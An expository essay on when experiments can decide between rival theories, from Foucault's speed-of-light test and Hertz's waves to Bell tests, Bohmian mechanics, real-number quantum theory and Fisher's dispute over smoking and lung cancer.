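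Léon Foucault solved this with a curved mirror centred on the axis of the spinning one, so that light from the spinning mirror came straight back wherever it hit the curved one. By then the spinning mirror had turned a little, so the returning image appeared at a fixed distance from the source, and the longer the light had taken, the greater that distance was. Foucault sent light along one path through air and another through water, and in April 1850 he found that it was slower in water. Hippolyte Fizeau got the same result about six weeks later.

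Many people took this as proof of the wave theory. A Royal Society notice reproduced by MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, treats a lower speed in water as implying that the wave theory is true. Duhem objected, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the error might lie only in an assumption about how water acts on the particles of light. Samueli agrees that the result refuted only Newton's model of refraction. *Reinterpreting Crucial Experiments* argues that Duhem confused crucial experiments with decisive ones. An experiment can be crucial to the choice between two theories without settling it beyond all doubt.

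Decades before Duhem, John Herschel remarked that the particle theory might have done as well as the wave theory if people had worked on it as hard. The historian Whewell called this view untenable once both theories had been tried on diffraction. By 1850, in Whewell's account, Newton's explanation of refraction was all that remained of the particle theory, so most of the argument was over before Foucault's test.

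### The photon

In 1887 Heinrich Hertz noticed that light from one electric spark made it easier for another spark to jump. In *Electric Waves*, the 1893 translation of his collected papers, he recalls that a glass plate stopped the effect, which at first seemed to rule out light as the cause. When he tried plates of rock crystal, he found that ultraviolet light was the cause, and he put the matter aside to return to his main work.

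Physicists later found that light was knocking electrons out of the metal. This is the photoelectric effect, and the simple wave theory gives the wrong account of it. A brighter wave carries more energy and should throw electrons out faster. In 1902 Philipp Lenard found that brighter light released more electrons but did not raise their maximum energy, which depended on the colour. In 1905 Albert Einstein proposed that light of frequency f delivers its energy in packets of size hf, where h is Planck's constant. An electron takes up one packet and spends at least an amount W on escaping from the metal, so its maximum energy is

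E = hf − W

For zinc, W is about 4.3 electronvolts (a small unit of energy). Violet light at the edge of the visible range has packets of about 3.1 electronvolts, so it releases no electrons however bright it is. Ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 250 nanometres has packets of about 5.0 electronvolts, so an electron escapes with at most 0.7. Robert Millikan had confirmed the equation by 1916 but still rejected Einstein's explanation. His caution was partly justified, because physicists later derived the same equation by treating the atoms with quantum theory and the light as an ordinary wave.

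Arthur Compton's experiments of 1923 were harder to explain away. He scattered X-rays from the electrons in graphite and found that some came out with a longer wavelength. A wave makes an electron vibrate at the wave's own frequency, so the scattered wave should have that frequency too. Compton instead treated the X-rays as particles, later called photons, with energy hf and momentum h/λ, where λ is the wavelength. If a photon bounces off an electron of mass m at an angle θ, and energy and momentum are conserved, its wavelength grows by

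Δλ = (h/mc)(1 − cos θ)

Here c is the speed of light and h/mc is 0.0024 nanometres. At a scattering angle of 90°, the wavelength increases by 3.4% for X-rays of 0.071 nanometres, but by only about one part in 200,000 for green light. Experiments with visible light had not detected this increase.

In 1924 Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater defended the wave theory in the way Duhem described, by supposing that energy and momentum are conserved only on average, not in each collision. The recoiling electron and the scattered X-ray would then appear at unrelated times. This defence failed in 1925, when Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger detected the two together far more often than chance would allow.

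Photons differ from Newton's particles. They produce Fresnel's diffraction patterns even when they pass through the apparatus one at a time, and the wave gives the probability of detecting one at each place. Arago had offered a choice between a body and an undulation, and 75 years after Foucault's test it was clear that neither option was right as he had meant it. The evidence available in 1850 justified choosing the wave theory over its rival, but it did not show that the wave theory was true.

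Duhem was right that refraction alone did not rule out particles. If we take a photon's momentum to be h/λ in water as it is in air, it is 4/3 times as large in water, because the wavelength is shorter. Momentum along the surface stays the same, as in Newton's derivation, so sin i / sin r is again 4/3, although the light moves more slowly in water. Newton wrongly assumed that a particle with more momentum must move faster.

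### Why closed circuits could not decide

Physicists in the nineteenth century also had two successful accounts of electricity. In Germany most of them explained electric forces as action at a distance, in which one charge or current acts on another directly across space. In 1846 Wilhelm Weber proposed a law for the force between two charges e and e′ at a distance r. In modern notation it is

F = (ee′/r²)(1 − ṙ²/2c² + r·r̈/c²)

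where ṙ is the rate at which the distance changes and r̈ is the rate at which ṙ changes. For charges at rest this is the ordinary inverse-square law. Franz Neumann had a different formula, which gave the energy of one current in the presence of another. In Britain, James Clerk Maxwell built on Michael Faraday's ideas and located the effects in a field, a condition of the space between the bodies, in which disturbances travel at the speed of light.

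Maxwell himself did not think the evidence had decided the matter. In the preface to his 1873 treatise, quoted in Wolfgang Pietsch's *Two electrodynamics between plurality and reduction*, he wrote that both methods had "succeeded in explaining the principal electromagnetic phenomena". Both had also produced a value for the speed of light.

In 1870 Hermann von Helmholtz wrote down one formula that covered the rivals. Buchwald (1985), in *From Maxwell to Microphysics*, gives it in a general form. For two short pieces of wire of lengths ds and ds′, carrying currents i and i′, it makes the energy of their interaction proportional to

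ii′ [cos ε / r + ½(1 − k) ∂²r/∂s∂s′] ds ds′

where r is the distance between the pieces, ε is the angle between them, and s and s′ are distances measured along the two wires. The constant k was adjustable. Setting it to 1 gives Neumann's formula, −1 gives Weber's, and 0 gives what Helmholtz took to be Maxwell's.

Most experiments could not determine k because they used closed circuits. The part of the formula that contains k is a rate of change along each wire, so adding it up along a wire leaves only a difference between the two ends. A closed circuit has no ends, so the sum is zero whatever the value of k. Buchwald (2001) notes in *A Potential Disagreement Between Helmholtz and Hertz* that this holds even if only one of the two circuits is closed.

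The difference can be large with open wires. For two parallel wires, each a metre long and a metre apart, with equal currents in the same direction, adding up the formula over all the pieces gives 0.934 − 0.414(1 − k). This is 0.934 for Neumann, 0.520 for Maxwell and 0.106 for Weber. But a current in an open wire piles up charge at the ends and stops almost at once, which leaves very little time to measure anything.

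In the 1870s, Helmholtz and his colleagues in Berlin tried to separate the rival accounts of electricity by experiment. In one kind of experiment, they tested whether a magnet would deflect the open end of a wire carrying a current, as Helmholtz's formula required, and found no deflection. In another, they spun an isolated metal arm near a magnet and detected a voltage at its end that, according to the formula, should not have been there. The formula had failed on its own, but Helmholtz could keep it by adding an ether that an electric force can polarize, shifting its positive and negative charges slightly apart. A strongly polarized ether would produce forces of its own and hide the ones he had looked for.

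Helmholtz also argued on theoretical grounds that Weber's law had "inconsistent and absurd" consequences. Weber replied in *On the Energy of Interaction* (1878), where he worked through the motion of a charged particle inside an electrified shell to show that these consequences did not arise.

### What Hertz's waves added

In 1879 the Berlin Academy offered a prize for experimental evidence of a link between electromagnetic forces and the polarization of insulators. Helmholtz had shown that one could reach Maxwell's equations from the older theories with three further assumptions:

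- A changing polarization in an insulator produces the same magnetic forces as a current.
- Electromagnetic forces can polarize an insulator, as electrostatic forces do.
- Air and empty space behave like other insulators.

The prize was for a test of either of the first two. Helmholtz suggested the problem to Hertz, who calculated that the effect would be barely observable and declined. According to MacTutor's *Hertz, Heinrich*, he also expected the work to take three years.

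Hertz returned to the problem in 1886, when he found that a spark could set off electrical oscillations in a short wire, each lasting about a hundred-millionth of a second. These were about a hundred times as fast as any physicists had studied, and they made open circuits useful in the laboratory. By November 1887 he had shown that polarization in an insulator acts like a current. He then decided that the assumption about air and empty space was the central one in Maxwell's theory. Finding waves that travelled through air at a finite speed would confirm all three assumptions together.

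To do this, Hertz sent one disturbance along a wire and another through the air from the same source, and compared them at different distances. If their speeds were equal, the two should have stayed in step. They did not, and the pattern looked as if the speed in air were infinite, as the older theories held. "Disheartened, I gave up experimenting", Hertz wrote. Some weeks later he repeated the measurements and saw that the speed in air had to be finite, though apparently greater than in the wire. He presented this work to the Berlin Academy in February 1888, according to *On the Process of Hertz's Conversion to Hertzian Waves* (Doncel, 1991).

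The difference in speed was an error. Hertz came to suspect reflections from the walls or from an iron stove 1.5 metres from the wire, rather than a flaw in Maxwell's theory, before anyone could show that the room was at fault. Henri Poincaré pointed out that Hertz had also miscalculated the period of the oscillations by a factor of √2. Hertz found nearly equal speeds in air and wire with shorter waves of about 30 centimetres, and Édouard Sarasin and Lucien de la Rive later confirmed the equality for long waves in a large hall in Geneva.

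His other results did not depend on an exact speed. He showed that the waves, like light, could be reflected from metal, focused with curved mirrors, bent with a prism and polarized. He concluded that Maxwell's theory definitely allowed these phenomena and that the other theories were "compelled to deny" them.

### What the waves left open

Hertz's conclusion applies to theories in which charges act instantly on each other with nothing in between taking part. Helmholtz's theory with an ether also produced waves, and Hertz had designed his experiments with that theory in mind. He preferred Maxwell's equations because they fitted his results with fewer assumptions. Those equations are a limiting case of Helmholtz's theory, in which the constant k is zero and the ether is infinitely easy to polarize. Hertz explained that in this limit, charge displaced in the ether completes every circuit. Since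 k has no effect in closed circuits, his detection of the waves made the constant irrelevant but did not determine its value.

A very polarizable ether is also hard to tell from an infinitely polarizable one. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the measured electrical capacities of two transparent materials, meaning how much each increases the charge that a pair of metal plates can store. In Maxwell's theory, the square of the refractive index between non-magnetic materials is ε₂/ε₁. From Buchwald's equations, Helmholtz's theory gives

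n² = (ε₂ − δ)/(ε₁ − δ)

where δ gets smaller as the ether becomes more polarizable. Experiments can only set an upper limit on δ, much as they can only set an upper limit on the mass of a particle that may have none.

Hertz treated Helmholtz's theory, in the limit of infinite polarizability, as one form of Maxwell's, because he held that "Maxwell's theory is Maxwell's system of equations". Buchwald thinks this conceals a real disagreement. For Helmholtz, charge was a substance that exerted forces, while for Maxwell it was a by-product of the field. Buchwald also argues that infinite polarizability has no clear physical meaning, so the limit removes the physical basis of Helmholtz's theory without supplying Maxwell's.

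Pietsch points out that modern electrodynamics treats charges as existing in their own right, as Weber did, alongside Maxwell's fields. He quotes the historian Olivier Darrigol, who calls Maxwell's original theory "a pure field theory". Pietsch concludes that the two programmes merged, and that the combined theory may contain more than it needs, since no experiment shows that both charges and fields are fundamental. In this sense, some of the old underdetermination remains in the theory that replaced the two rivals. Pietsch is less convincing when he suggests that abandoning the particle theory of light was a mistake, because nothing physicists could measure in 1850 was evidence for photons.

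Action at a distance can also include a delay. Bernhard Riemann and Carl Neumann tried this in the nineteenth century to bring light into the older framework. Their attempts failed, but in 1949 John Wheeler and Richard Feynman published a more successful version in *Classical Electrodynamics in Terms of Direct Interparticle Action*. In their theory, charges act directly on one another, with half of each effect arriving after its cause and half before it. If the universe contains enough matter to absorb all the light that charges give off, the charges move just as they do in the ordinary theory with delayed fields.

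## Can hidden variables in quantum physics be tested?

Quantum mechanics, the theory of light and atoms that physicists developed in the 1920s, usually gives only the probabilities of measurement results. If a vertically polarized photon meets a filter tilted at 45°, it has an even chance of getting through, and the theory does not explain why one photon passes and another does not. The photons may differ in some way that nobody has observed. Physicists call such an unobserved quantity a hidden variable.

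In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics leaves something out. A later, simpler version of their argument uses pairs of photons that physicists call entangled. Some atoms emit such pairs with matching polarizations, so if both photons meet filters set at the same angle, either both pass or neither does. Someone who tests the left photon can predict with certainty what the right one will do at that angle, however far away it is. If testing the left photon cannot affect the right one, the right one must already have had a property that fixed its result. The experimenter could have chosen any other angle, so the right photon must have had such a property for every angle. Quantum mechanics does not include these properties in its description of the pair.

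### Von Neumann's proof

Many physicists believed that a 1932 book by the mathematician John von Neumann had already shown hidden variables to be impossible. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, trace his proof to four assumptions. The problematic one is that the average of a sum of quantities equals the sum of their averages, even when the quantities can't be measured together. Quantum mechanics obeys this rule, but von Neumann also applied it to groups of particles that share the same hidden variables. Every particle in such a group gives the same result for a given measurement, so the average equals that result, and the individual results would have to add up too.

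They cannot, as the spin of an electron shows. In suitable units, a measurement of spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. Let X and Y be the spins along two directions at right angles, and D the spin along the diagonal between them. In quantum mechanics

X + Y = √2 D

and the averages over many electrons fit this equation. If hidden variables fixed all three results for a single electron, X + Y would be −2, 0 or 2, while √2 D would be −1.41 or 1.41. The two sides could never be equal.

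The proof has a gap because the results for X, Y and D need not add up for a single electron. Each measurement takes a different arrangement of the apparatus, so no experiment shows that they do. A hidden-variable theory only has to get the averages right for the whole collection of electrons.

Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, pointed this out in 1935. According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), physicists almost completely ignored her for nearly 30 years, until John Bell found the same gap independently. Bell later called the proof "foolish". *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks, 2018) defends von Neumann, arguing that he claimed only to exclude hidden variables that fit the mathematical framework of quantum mechanics. Even if Dieks is right, physicists took the proof to exclude far more.

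### Bohm's theory

In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that worked. In it, every particle has a definite position at all times, and a wave guides its motion. The wave is the same one that standard quantum mechanics uses, and it obeys the same equation, named after Erwin Schrödinger. At each point it has a density n and a phase S, which records where the wave is in its cycle. Bohm's additional law, the guiding equation, gives the velocity of a particle of mass m as

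v = (ħ/m)∇S

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and ∇S is the rate at which the phase changes from place to place.

The predictions match because Schrödinger's equation implies

∂n/∂t = −∇·(nv)

which also describes how the density of a crowd of particles changes if they move with velocity v. If the particles start out with density n, they therefore have density n at every later time. Standard quantum mechanics uses the same n as the probability of finding a particle at each place. Measurements of other quantities also end in the position of something, such as a pointer, so the two theories agree on those results too. In Bohm's theory, the results look random only because nobody knows exactly where each particle started.

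For two entangled particles, S depends on both positions, so the velocity of each particle depends on where the other is at that moment, however far apart they are. The theory is therefore nonlocal, meaning that what happens in one place can immediately affect what happens in another. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen had assumed that this does not happen. Nobody can use the effect to send a message, because nobody can control the particles' starting positions well enough.

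### The most that local hidden variables allow

In 1964 Bell proved that no hidden-variable theory can avoid this influence at a distance and still match all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Experimenters mostly use the CHSH inequality, a version of his result that John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969.

A source sends one particle of each pair to Alice and the other to Bob, who is far away. Alice measures one of two quantities, A₁ or A₂, and Bob measures B₁ or B₂. Each result is +1 or −1; for a photon, these could stand for passing a filter or not. Suppose that hidden variables fix all four possible results for each pair, and that neither person's result depends on what the other chooses to measure. Then for each pair we can write

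A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂)

If B₁ and B₂ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first is zero and the second is 2 or −2. Either way, the total is 2 or −2.

Alice and Bob can measure only one of the four products on any one pair, so they choose their measurements at random and collect the products from different pairs. Let E stand for the average of a product. If their choices have nothing to do with the hidden variables, each of the four samples is representative of all the pairs, and the quantity

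S = E(A₁B₁) + E(A₁B₂) + E(A₂B₁) − E(A₂B₂)

must lie between −2 and 2. The limit also holds if the hidden variables fix only the probabilities of each person's results, because extra randomness on either side cannot raise the average above 2.

Quantum mechanics predicts a larger value. If the two filters are at an angle φ to each other, matched photons give the same result with probability cos²φ and different results with probability sin²φ. The average product is therefore cos²φ − sin²φ, or cos 2φ. The following settings give the largest S:

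| Alice's filter | Bob's filter | Angle between them | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (A₁) | 22.5° (B₁) | 22.5° | 0.707 |
| 0° (A₁) | −22.5° (B₂) | 22.5° | 0.707 |
| 45° (A₂) | 22.5° (B₁) | 22.5° | 0.707 |
| 45° (A₂) | −22.5° (B₂) | 67.5° | −0.707 |

Adding the first three and subtracting the fourth gives S = 2.83, or 2√2.

No other measurements on any quantum system give a larger S. In quantum mechanics, one can represent each measurement by an arrow of length 1, so that the average product of Alice's and Bob's results is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The brackets then become the sum and the difference of Bob's two arrows. If these are at an angle θ, the sum has length 2 cos(θ/2) and the difference has length 2 sin(θ/2). S is largest when one of Alice's arrows points along the sum and the other along the difference, which gives 2 cos(θ/2) + 2 sin(θ/2). The maximum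 is 2√2, when θ is 90° and both lengths are √2. If each result were instead fixed at +1 or −1, one bracket would always be zero.

### From calcium atoms to diamonds

Carl Kocher and Eugene Commins had already measured pairs of photons from calcium atoms in 1967, but only with their polarizers parallel or at right angles. Local hidden-variable theories can match the predictions of quantum mechanics at those angles, so the results could not distinguish between them. In *Experimental Test of Local Hidden-Variable Theories* (1972), Freedman and Clauser used a similar apparatus with better polarizers and set them at angles between those two.

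A lamp excited a beam of calcium atoms, some of which then emitted a green photon and, about five billionths of a second later, a violet one. Each polarizer was a stack of ten tilted glass sheets. The experimenters compared the rate R(φ) at which both detectors fired, with the polarizers at an angle φ, with the rate R₀ when they had removed both polarizers. For this arrangement, a relative of the CHSH inequality requires local hidden variables to satisfy

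δ = |R(22.5°) − R(67.5°)|/R₀ − 1/4 ≤ 0

The detectors registered at most about one pair every three seconds. After about 200 hours, the two ratios were 0.400 and 0.100, so δ was 0.050 ± 0.008. Quantum mechanics predicts about 0.051 when the polarizers' imperfections are taken into account.

The experiment left two loopholes. Fewer than two photons in a thousand reached a detector and made it fire, so Freedman and Clauser had to assume that a photon's chance of detection did not depend on whether it had passed through a polarizer. The polarizers also stayed in place for 100 seconds at a time, long enough for some unknown signal to carry a polarizer's setting from one side to the other.

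Alain Aspect's group in Orsay improved on this in 1982. In *Experimental Realization of Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen-Bohm Gedankenexperiment*, Aspect, Grangier and Roger (1982) used polarizers with two exits to detect photons with either result, and found S = 2.697 ± 0.015. Later that year, in *Experimental Test of Bell's Inequalities Using Time-Varying Analyzers*, Aspect, Dalibard and Roger (1982) used a switch on each side to send each photon to one of two polarizers set at different angles. The switches changed over about every 10 billionths of a second, while light needed 40 billionths to cross the 12 metres between the two sides. The result exceeded the local limit by five standard deviations. However, the switches changed at regular intervals, so their positions were predictable, and the detectors still missed most of the photons.

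In 2015 a group in Delft closed both loopholes in one experiment, reported in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen et al., 2015). The group used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. Each electron emitted a photon entangled with its spin, and the photons met at a station between the two laboratories. A particular pattern of detections there showed that the electrons were entangled with each other. The group counted every trial that began with this pattern, so losing photons reduced the number of trials without biasing the results. They also chose the measurement settings at random and finished measuring before light could travel from one diamond to the other, which takes 4.3 millionths of a second.

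The first run of 245 trials gave S = 2.42 ± 0.20. The calculated probability that a local theory would produce a violation at least this large was 0.039, which is fairly weak evidence on its own. A second run, described in *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016), gave S = 2.35 ± 0.18. Within three months of the first run, two groups using photons and very efficient detectors reported much stronger results. Marissa Giustina's group in Vienna put the corresponding probability below one in 10³⁰.

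### What one must still assume

The derivation of the limit assumes that the choice of settings is independent of the hidden variables. Random number generators make a connection implausible, but some past event could have influenced both the generators and the particles. In 2018 physicists chose the settings using light from quasars, which are extremely bright and distant galactic centres, so any such event must have happened more than seven billion years ago. Since everything in the universe shares a past, no experiment can completely exclude a common influence.

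Still, this is a weak defence of local hidden variables. The common cause would have to arrange the settings and the particles so that the results agreed with quantum mechanics every time, whether the experimenters chose the settings with a random number generator or with light from a quasar. Medical trials also depend on random choices being unrelated to hidden causes, and few people would doubt a trial on these grounds alone.

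The argument also assumes that each measurement has a single result and that later choices do not affect earlier events. Some physicists reject one of these assumptions, most often the first. In the many-worlds interpretation, for example, every possible result occurs in some branch of the world. For those who accept both assumptions, Clauser and Shimony (1978) wrote that the early tests left a choice between giving up the realism of most working scientists and revising our ideas of space and time.

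Bohm's theory takes the second option, so Alice's result can depend on what Bob measures. The limit of 2 therefore does not apply, and the theory predicts 2√2, as standard quantum mechanics does. Experiments have distinguished quantum mechanics from local hidden-variable theories but not from Bohm's theory.

Bell's theorem, which made local hidden variables testable, came 29 years after the paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, and the first test came eight years later. For most of that time, the main obstacle was that nobody knew which measurement to make. The case is also an unusual one to count because quantum mechanics was being compared with a class of possible theories, and nobody had worked out a local theory that fitted all the quantum data of the time.

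### Photons in a place they should not reach

In July 2025, *Energy–speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics* (Sharoglazova, Puplauskis and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment by a group at the University of Twente that seemed to count against Bohm's theory. The group trapped light between two mirrors about 15 micrometres apart, where photons move sideways as if they had a small mass. They shaped one mirror to form a channel, or waveguide, leading to a step in potential energy. A classical particle with too little energy to climb the step would bounce off its edge, but a quantum wave reaches a short distance into the step, fading exponentially, although all the photons eventually come back.

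To measure how fast the photons moved inside the step, the group added a second waveguide beside the first. Light leaks from one to the other at a known rate J₀, about 40 billion per second. After a short time t, the share of the light in the second waveguide should be (J₀t)². A photon with speed v takes a time x/v to travel a distance x past the edge, so the share there should be (J₀x/v)². For example, a share of 4% at 10 micrometres means the speed is about 2,000 kilometres per second, while 16% at the same distance means it is about 1,000.

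For photons with enough energy to climb the step, this method agreed with Bohm's guiding equation. For photons with too little energy, it gave speeds around 2,000 kilometres per second, which rose as the energy fell. The guiding equation calculates velocity from how the phase changes from place to place. The group measured that change separately by making the light interfere with its mirror image, and got a velocity of 59 ± 42 kilometres per second, which is consistent with zero. They concluded that photons were moving fast where Bohm's theory predicts they are at rest.

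Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet (2025) replied in *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"* that the experiment does not challenge Bohm's theory. They pointed out that the group had calculated the speeds from the density of light in the two waveguides, and Bohm's theory predicts the same density as standard quantum mechanics. They also estimated that light escaping through the mirrors would give the photons a Bohmian velocity of about 30 kilometres per second, which fits the interference measurement.

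*Velocity of a Quantum Particle in a Classically Forbidden Region* (Beck, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) explains why the method works for one kind of photon and fails for the other by treating the wave inside the step as the sum of two patterns. One has the same sign in both waveguides, and the other has opposite signs. At the edge of the step they are equally strong and cancel in the second waveguide, so all the light is in the first. If the photons can climb the step, the patterns drift out of phase as they travel, and light builds up in the second waveguide at a rate set by J₀. If the photons cannot climb it, the patterns stay in phase, but the one with opposite signs fades faster. They therefore cancel less completely with depth, and the second waveguide's share of the light grows towards one half. This growth comes from the difference in fading, so it does not measure how long the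 photons have been travelling.

The experimenters, Klaers, Sharoglazova and Puplauskis, reject this in their reply, *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics* (2025, revised 2026). They agree that Bohm's theory gives the right density and dispute only the guiding equation. They note that the share in the second waveguide at first grows with the square of the distance for both kinds of photon. To show that the measured speed could be real, they construct a variant of Bohm's theory in which photons enter the step at that speed and turn back at random depths. For a simple step, this variant gives the same density as standard quantum mechanics.

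This variant supports the critics on the main point. If photons can move at two different speeds and produce the same density, measuring the density cannot show which speed is right. Klaers and colleagues also note that one can change Bohm's guiding equation in unlimited ways without affecting the density, by adding flows that never pile up anywhere. Bohm's theory therefore has rivals of its own kind that the same measurements cannot exclude. Aephraim Steinberg, a physicist who has worked on tunnelling times for 20 years, told Physics World that a question such as how long a particle spends in a region can have several answers in quantum mechanics.

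### Quantum theory with real numbers only

Standard quantum mechanics uses complex numbers, which have the form a + bi with i² = −1. For years physicists thought that a version with only real numbers would make the same predictions. The usual way to build one is to give each system an extra two-state label and store the two parts of each complex number separately. For example, 0.6 + 0.8i becomes 0.6 under one label and 0.8 under the other. The probability is still the sum of the squares, 0.36 + 0.64. The method also reaches the quantum maximum of 2√2 in experiments like Bell's, in which one source supplies several distant laboratories.

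*Quantum theory based on real numbers can be experimentally falsified* (Renou, Trillo and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that distinguishes quantum theory with real numbers from quantum theory with complex numbers. It uses two independent sources of particle pairs. One source sends a particle each to Alice and Bob, and the other sends one each to Bob and Charlie. Bob measures his two particles together, which entangles Alice's and Charlie's particles even though those two never interacted. Alice and Charlie then perform three combined CHSH tests. The total score can reach 6√2 (about 8.49) with complex numbers, but at most about 7.66 with real numbers. In 2022 a group using superconducting circuits scored 8.09 ± 0.01.

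The calculation of 7.66 relies on the standard rule for combining systems. The label replaces i, but two independent sources each have their own label, whereas standard quantum mechanics has a single i for everything. In 2025 several papers proposed other rules for combining systems that let a theory using only real numbers recover all the standard predictions. The version by Timothée Hoffreumon and Mischa Woods matches standard quantum mechanics piece by piece, so it is arguably the same theory in another notation.

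Hoffreumon and Woods (2026), in *Quantum theory based on real numbers cannot be experimentally falsified*, then showed that the equivalence returns even with the usual rule if independence is defined differently. Renou and colleagues count two sources as independent if their joint state is the product of two separate states. Experimenters cannot observe this directly and can only check that measurements on particles from the two sources are uncorrelated. In standard quantum mechanics, any state that passes this check is a product, but with real numbers some states pass without being products. If such states count as independent, the real theory can reproduce every result that standard quantum mechanics predicts for any finite network.

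The experiments therefore ruled out the real theory as Renou and colleagues defined it, but not the version with the weaker definition. The drawback of that version is that sources that seem unrelated would share correlations that no separate measurements can reveal. Hoffreumon and Woods suggest that the sources could have inherited these correlations from the early universe. A defender of local hidden variables can also appeal to a shared past, but that past would have to produce the observed violations of Bell's inequality. The correlations in the real theory, by contrast, have no visible effect in any experiment whose results agree with standard quantum mechanics.

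The two theories are still not empirically equivalent, because the real one allows some results that the standard one forbids. In standard quantum mechanics, if two states of a pair of particles differ at all, people who measure the particles separately and compare their results can eventually tell the states apart. The real theory allows pairs of states that only a joint measurement on both particles can distinguish. Finding such states in an experiment would refute standard quantum mechanics but not the real theory.

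## What happened when statistical explanations met an experiment?

Physicists testing hidden variables could choose what to measure and when, but doctors and economists often have only records of what people did. In such records, a hidden common cause can produce the same pattern as a causal effect.

Suppose X is a habit that half the population has, and Y is a disease. In account A, the habit causes the disease, raising the risk from 20% to 80%. In account B, the habit is harmless, but half the population has a hidden factor that always causes the habit and raises the risk of the disease from 20% to 80%. Nobody without the factor has the habit.

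| Share of the population | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Has X and Y | 40% | 40% |
| Has X only | 10% | 10% |
| Has Y only | 10% | 10% |
| Has neither | 40% | 40% |
| Gets Y if everyone has to take up X | 80% | 50% |
| Gets Y if nobody may take up X | 20% | 50% |

An observer can see only the first four rows, and the two accounts match on them however many people the observer counts. An intervention distinguishes the accounts. In account B, forcing the habit on everyone leaves the hidden factor in the same half of the population, so the disease rate is 50%, the average of 80% and 20%. The two accounts are therefore not empirically equivalent.

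Many other accounts fit the same four figures. If everyone had to take up the habit, the people who already have it would contribute 40 percentage points to the disease rate. Nobody has ever observed the other half with the habit, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points. From the observations alone, we can conclude only that the disease rate would be between 40% and 90%.

### Fisher's inherited cause

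In the 1950s several large studies found far more lung cancer among smokers than among non-smokers. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had made randomized experiments standard practice, objected that none of these studies was an experiment. In *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), a collection of his letters and articles on the subject, he suggested that the early stages of cancer might make people want to smoke, or that a person's genes might influence both smoking and cancer. The second suggestion has the form of account B.

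Fisher had evidence for one part of his explanation, that genes influence smoking. Among male twins in Germany, 24% of identical pairs had clearly different smoking habits, compared with 51% of non-identical pairs. A critic replied that identical twins might copy each other more. Fisher then obtained figures for 53 pairs of identical female twins. Smoking habits differed in 4 of the 27 pairs separated around birth and in 5 of the 26 pairs who grew up together. These results made it likely that genes influence smoking, but Fisher's explanation also needed the same genes to cause lung cancer, and he had no evidence of that.

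Fisher also argued that if smoke in the lungs causes cancer, smokers who inhale should get it more often. In a study by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, he counted 399 inhalers among the men with lung cancer, fewer than the roughly 445 he would have expected if inhaling made no difference. The count depended on how patients described their own smoking, so it was weaker evidence than he suggested.

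According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, most scientists rejected the genetic explanation because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, and a population's genes do not change that fast. Fisher answered that the rise could have a separate cause, and that smoking did not explain it either, since lung cancer had increased faster among men while smoking had increased more among women. But lung cancer takes decades to develop, and women had taken up smoking later than men. Women's lung cancer rates rose steeply in the following decades.

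### How strong the hidden cause would have to be

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), worked out how strong Fisher's hidden cause would have to be. Suppose that smoking has no effect, and that a hidden factor multiplies the risk of lung cancer by R. If a share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers have the factor, the smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is

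[1 + (R − 1)p₁] / [1 + (R − 1)p₀]

This never exceeds p₁/p₀, however large R is. So if smokers have nine times the risk, the hidden factor must be at least nine times as common among them to explain it. If 10% of non-smokers have the factor, at least 90% of smokers must have it too, and if 12% of non-smokers have it, the factor cannot explain the difference in risk. For heavy smokers the ratio was about 60, so at most one non-smoker in 60 could have the factor. Like Bell's inequality, which came five years later, the bound covers a whole class of hidden causes, including unidentified ones.

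The requirement is in fact stricter. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, show that if a factor is a times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk by b, it can produce a ratio of at most

ab / (a + b − 1)

They apply this to a study by Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn, in which smokers had 10.73 times the risk of non-smokers. If a and b were both 10.73, the hidden factor could account for a ratio of at most 5.63, and smokers would still have almost twice the risk. To explain the whole difference, a and b would both have to be about 21.

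A bound of this kind is a threshold and does not give the probability that such a factor exists (*A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis*, 2026). Cornfield and colleagues had to add their own judgement that "no such agent has been found or suggested" (quoted in *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis*, 2021). They also compared how well each explanation fitted the other evidence. For example, Joseph Berkson had suggested that the studies happened to select unusually healthy non-smokers. Cornfield and colleagues replied that if he was right, the difference between smokers and non-smokers should have shrunk as the studies went on, but it grew (Zwahlen, 2009, *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*).

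The bound is much less useful when the association is weak. In Hammond and Horn's study, smokers were only 1.7 times as likely as nonsmokers to die of coronary heart disease. Ding and VanderWeele (2014) note in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* that another study had found bad temper to be 2.6 times as common among smokers, so Cornfield's bound could not exclude bad temper as the hidden cause.

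Nobody could ethically make a random group of young people smoke for decades. But researchers did run a trial in which they advised about half of 1,445 male smokers to quit. After ten years, 18 men in the advised group and 24 in the other had died of lung cancer, a difference too small to settle whether smoking causes the disease.

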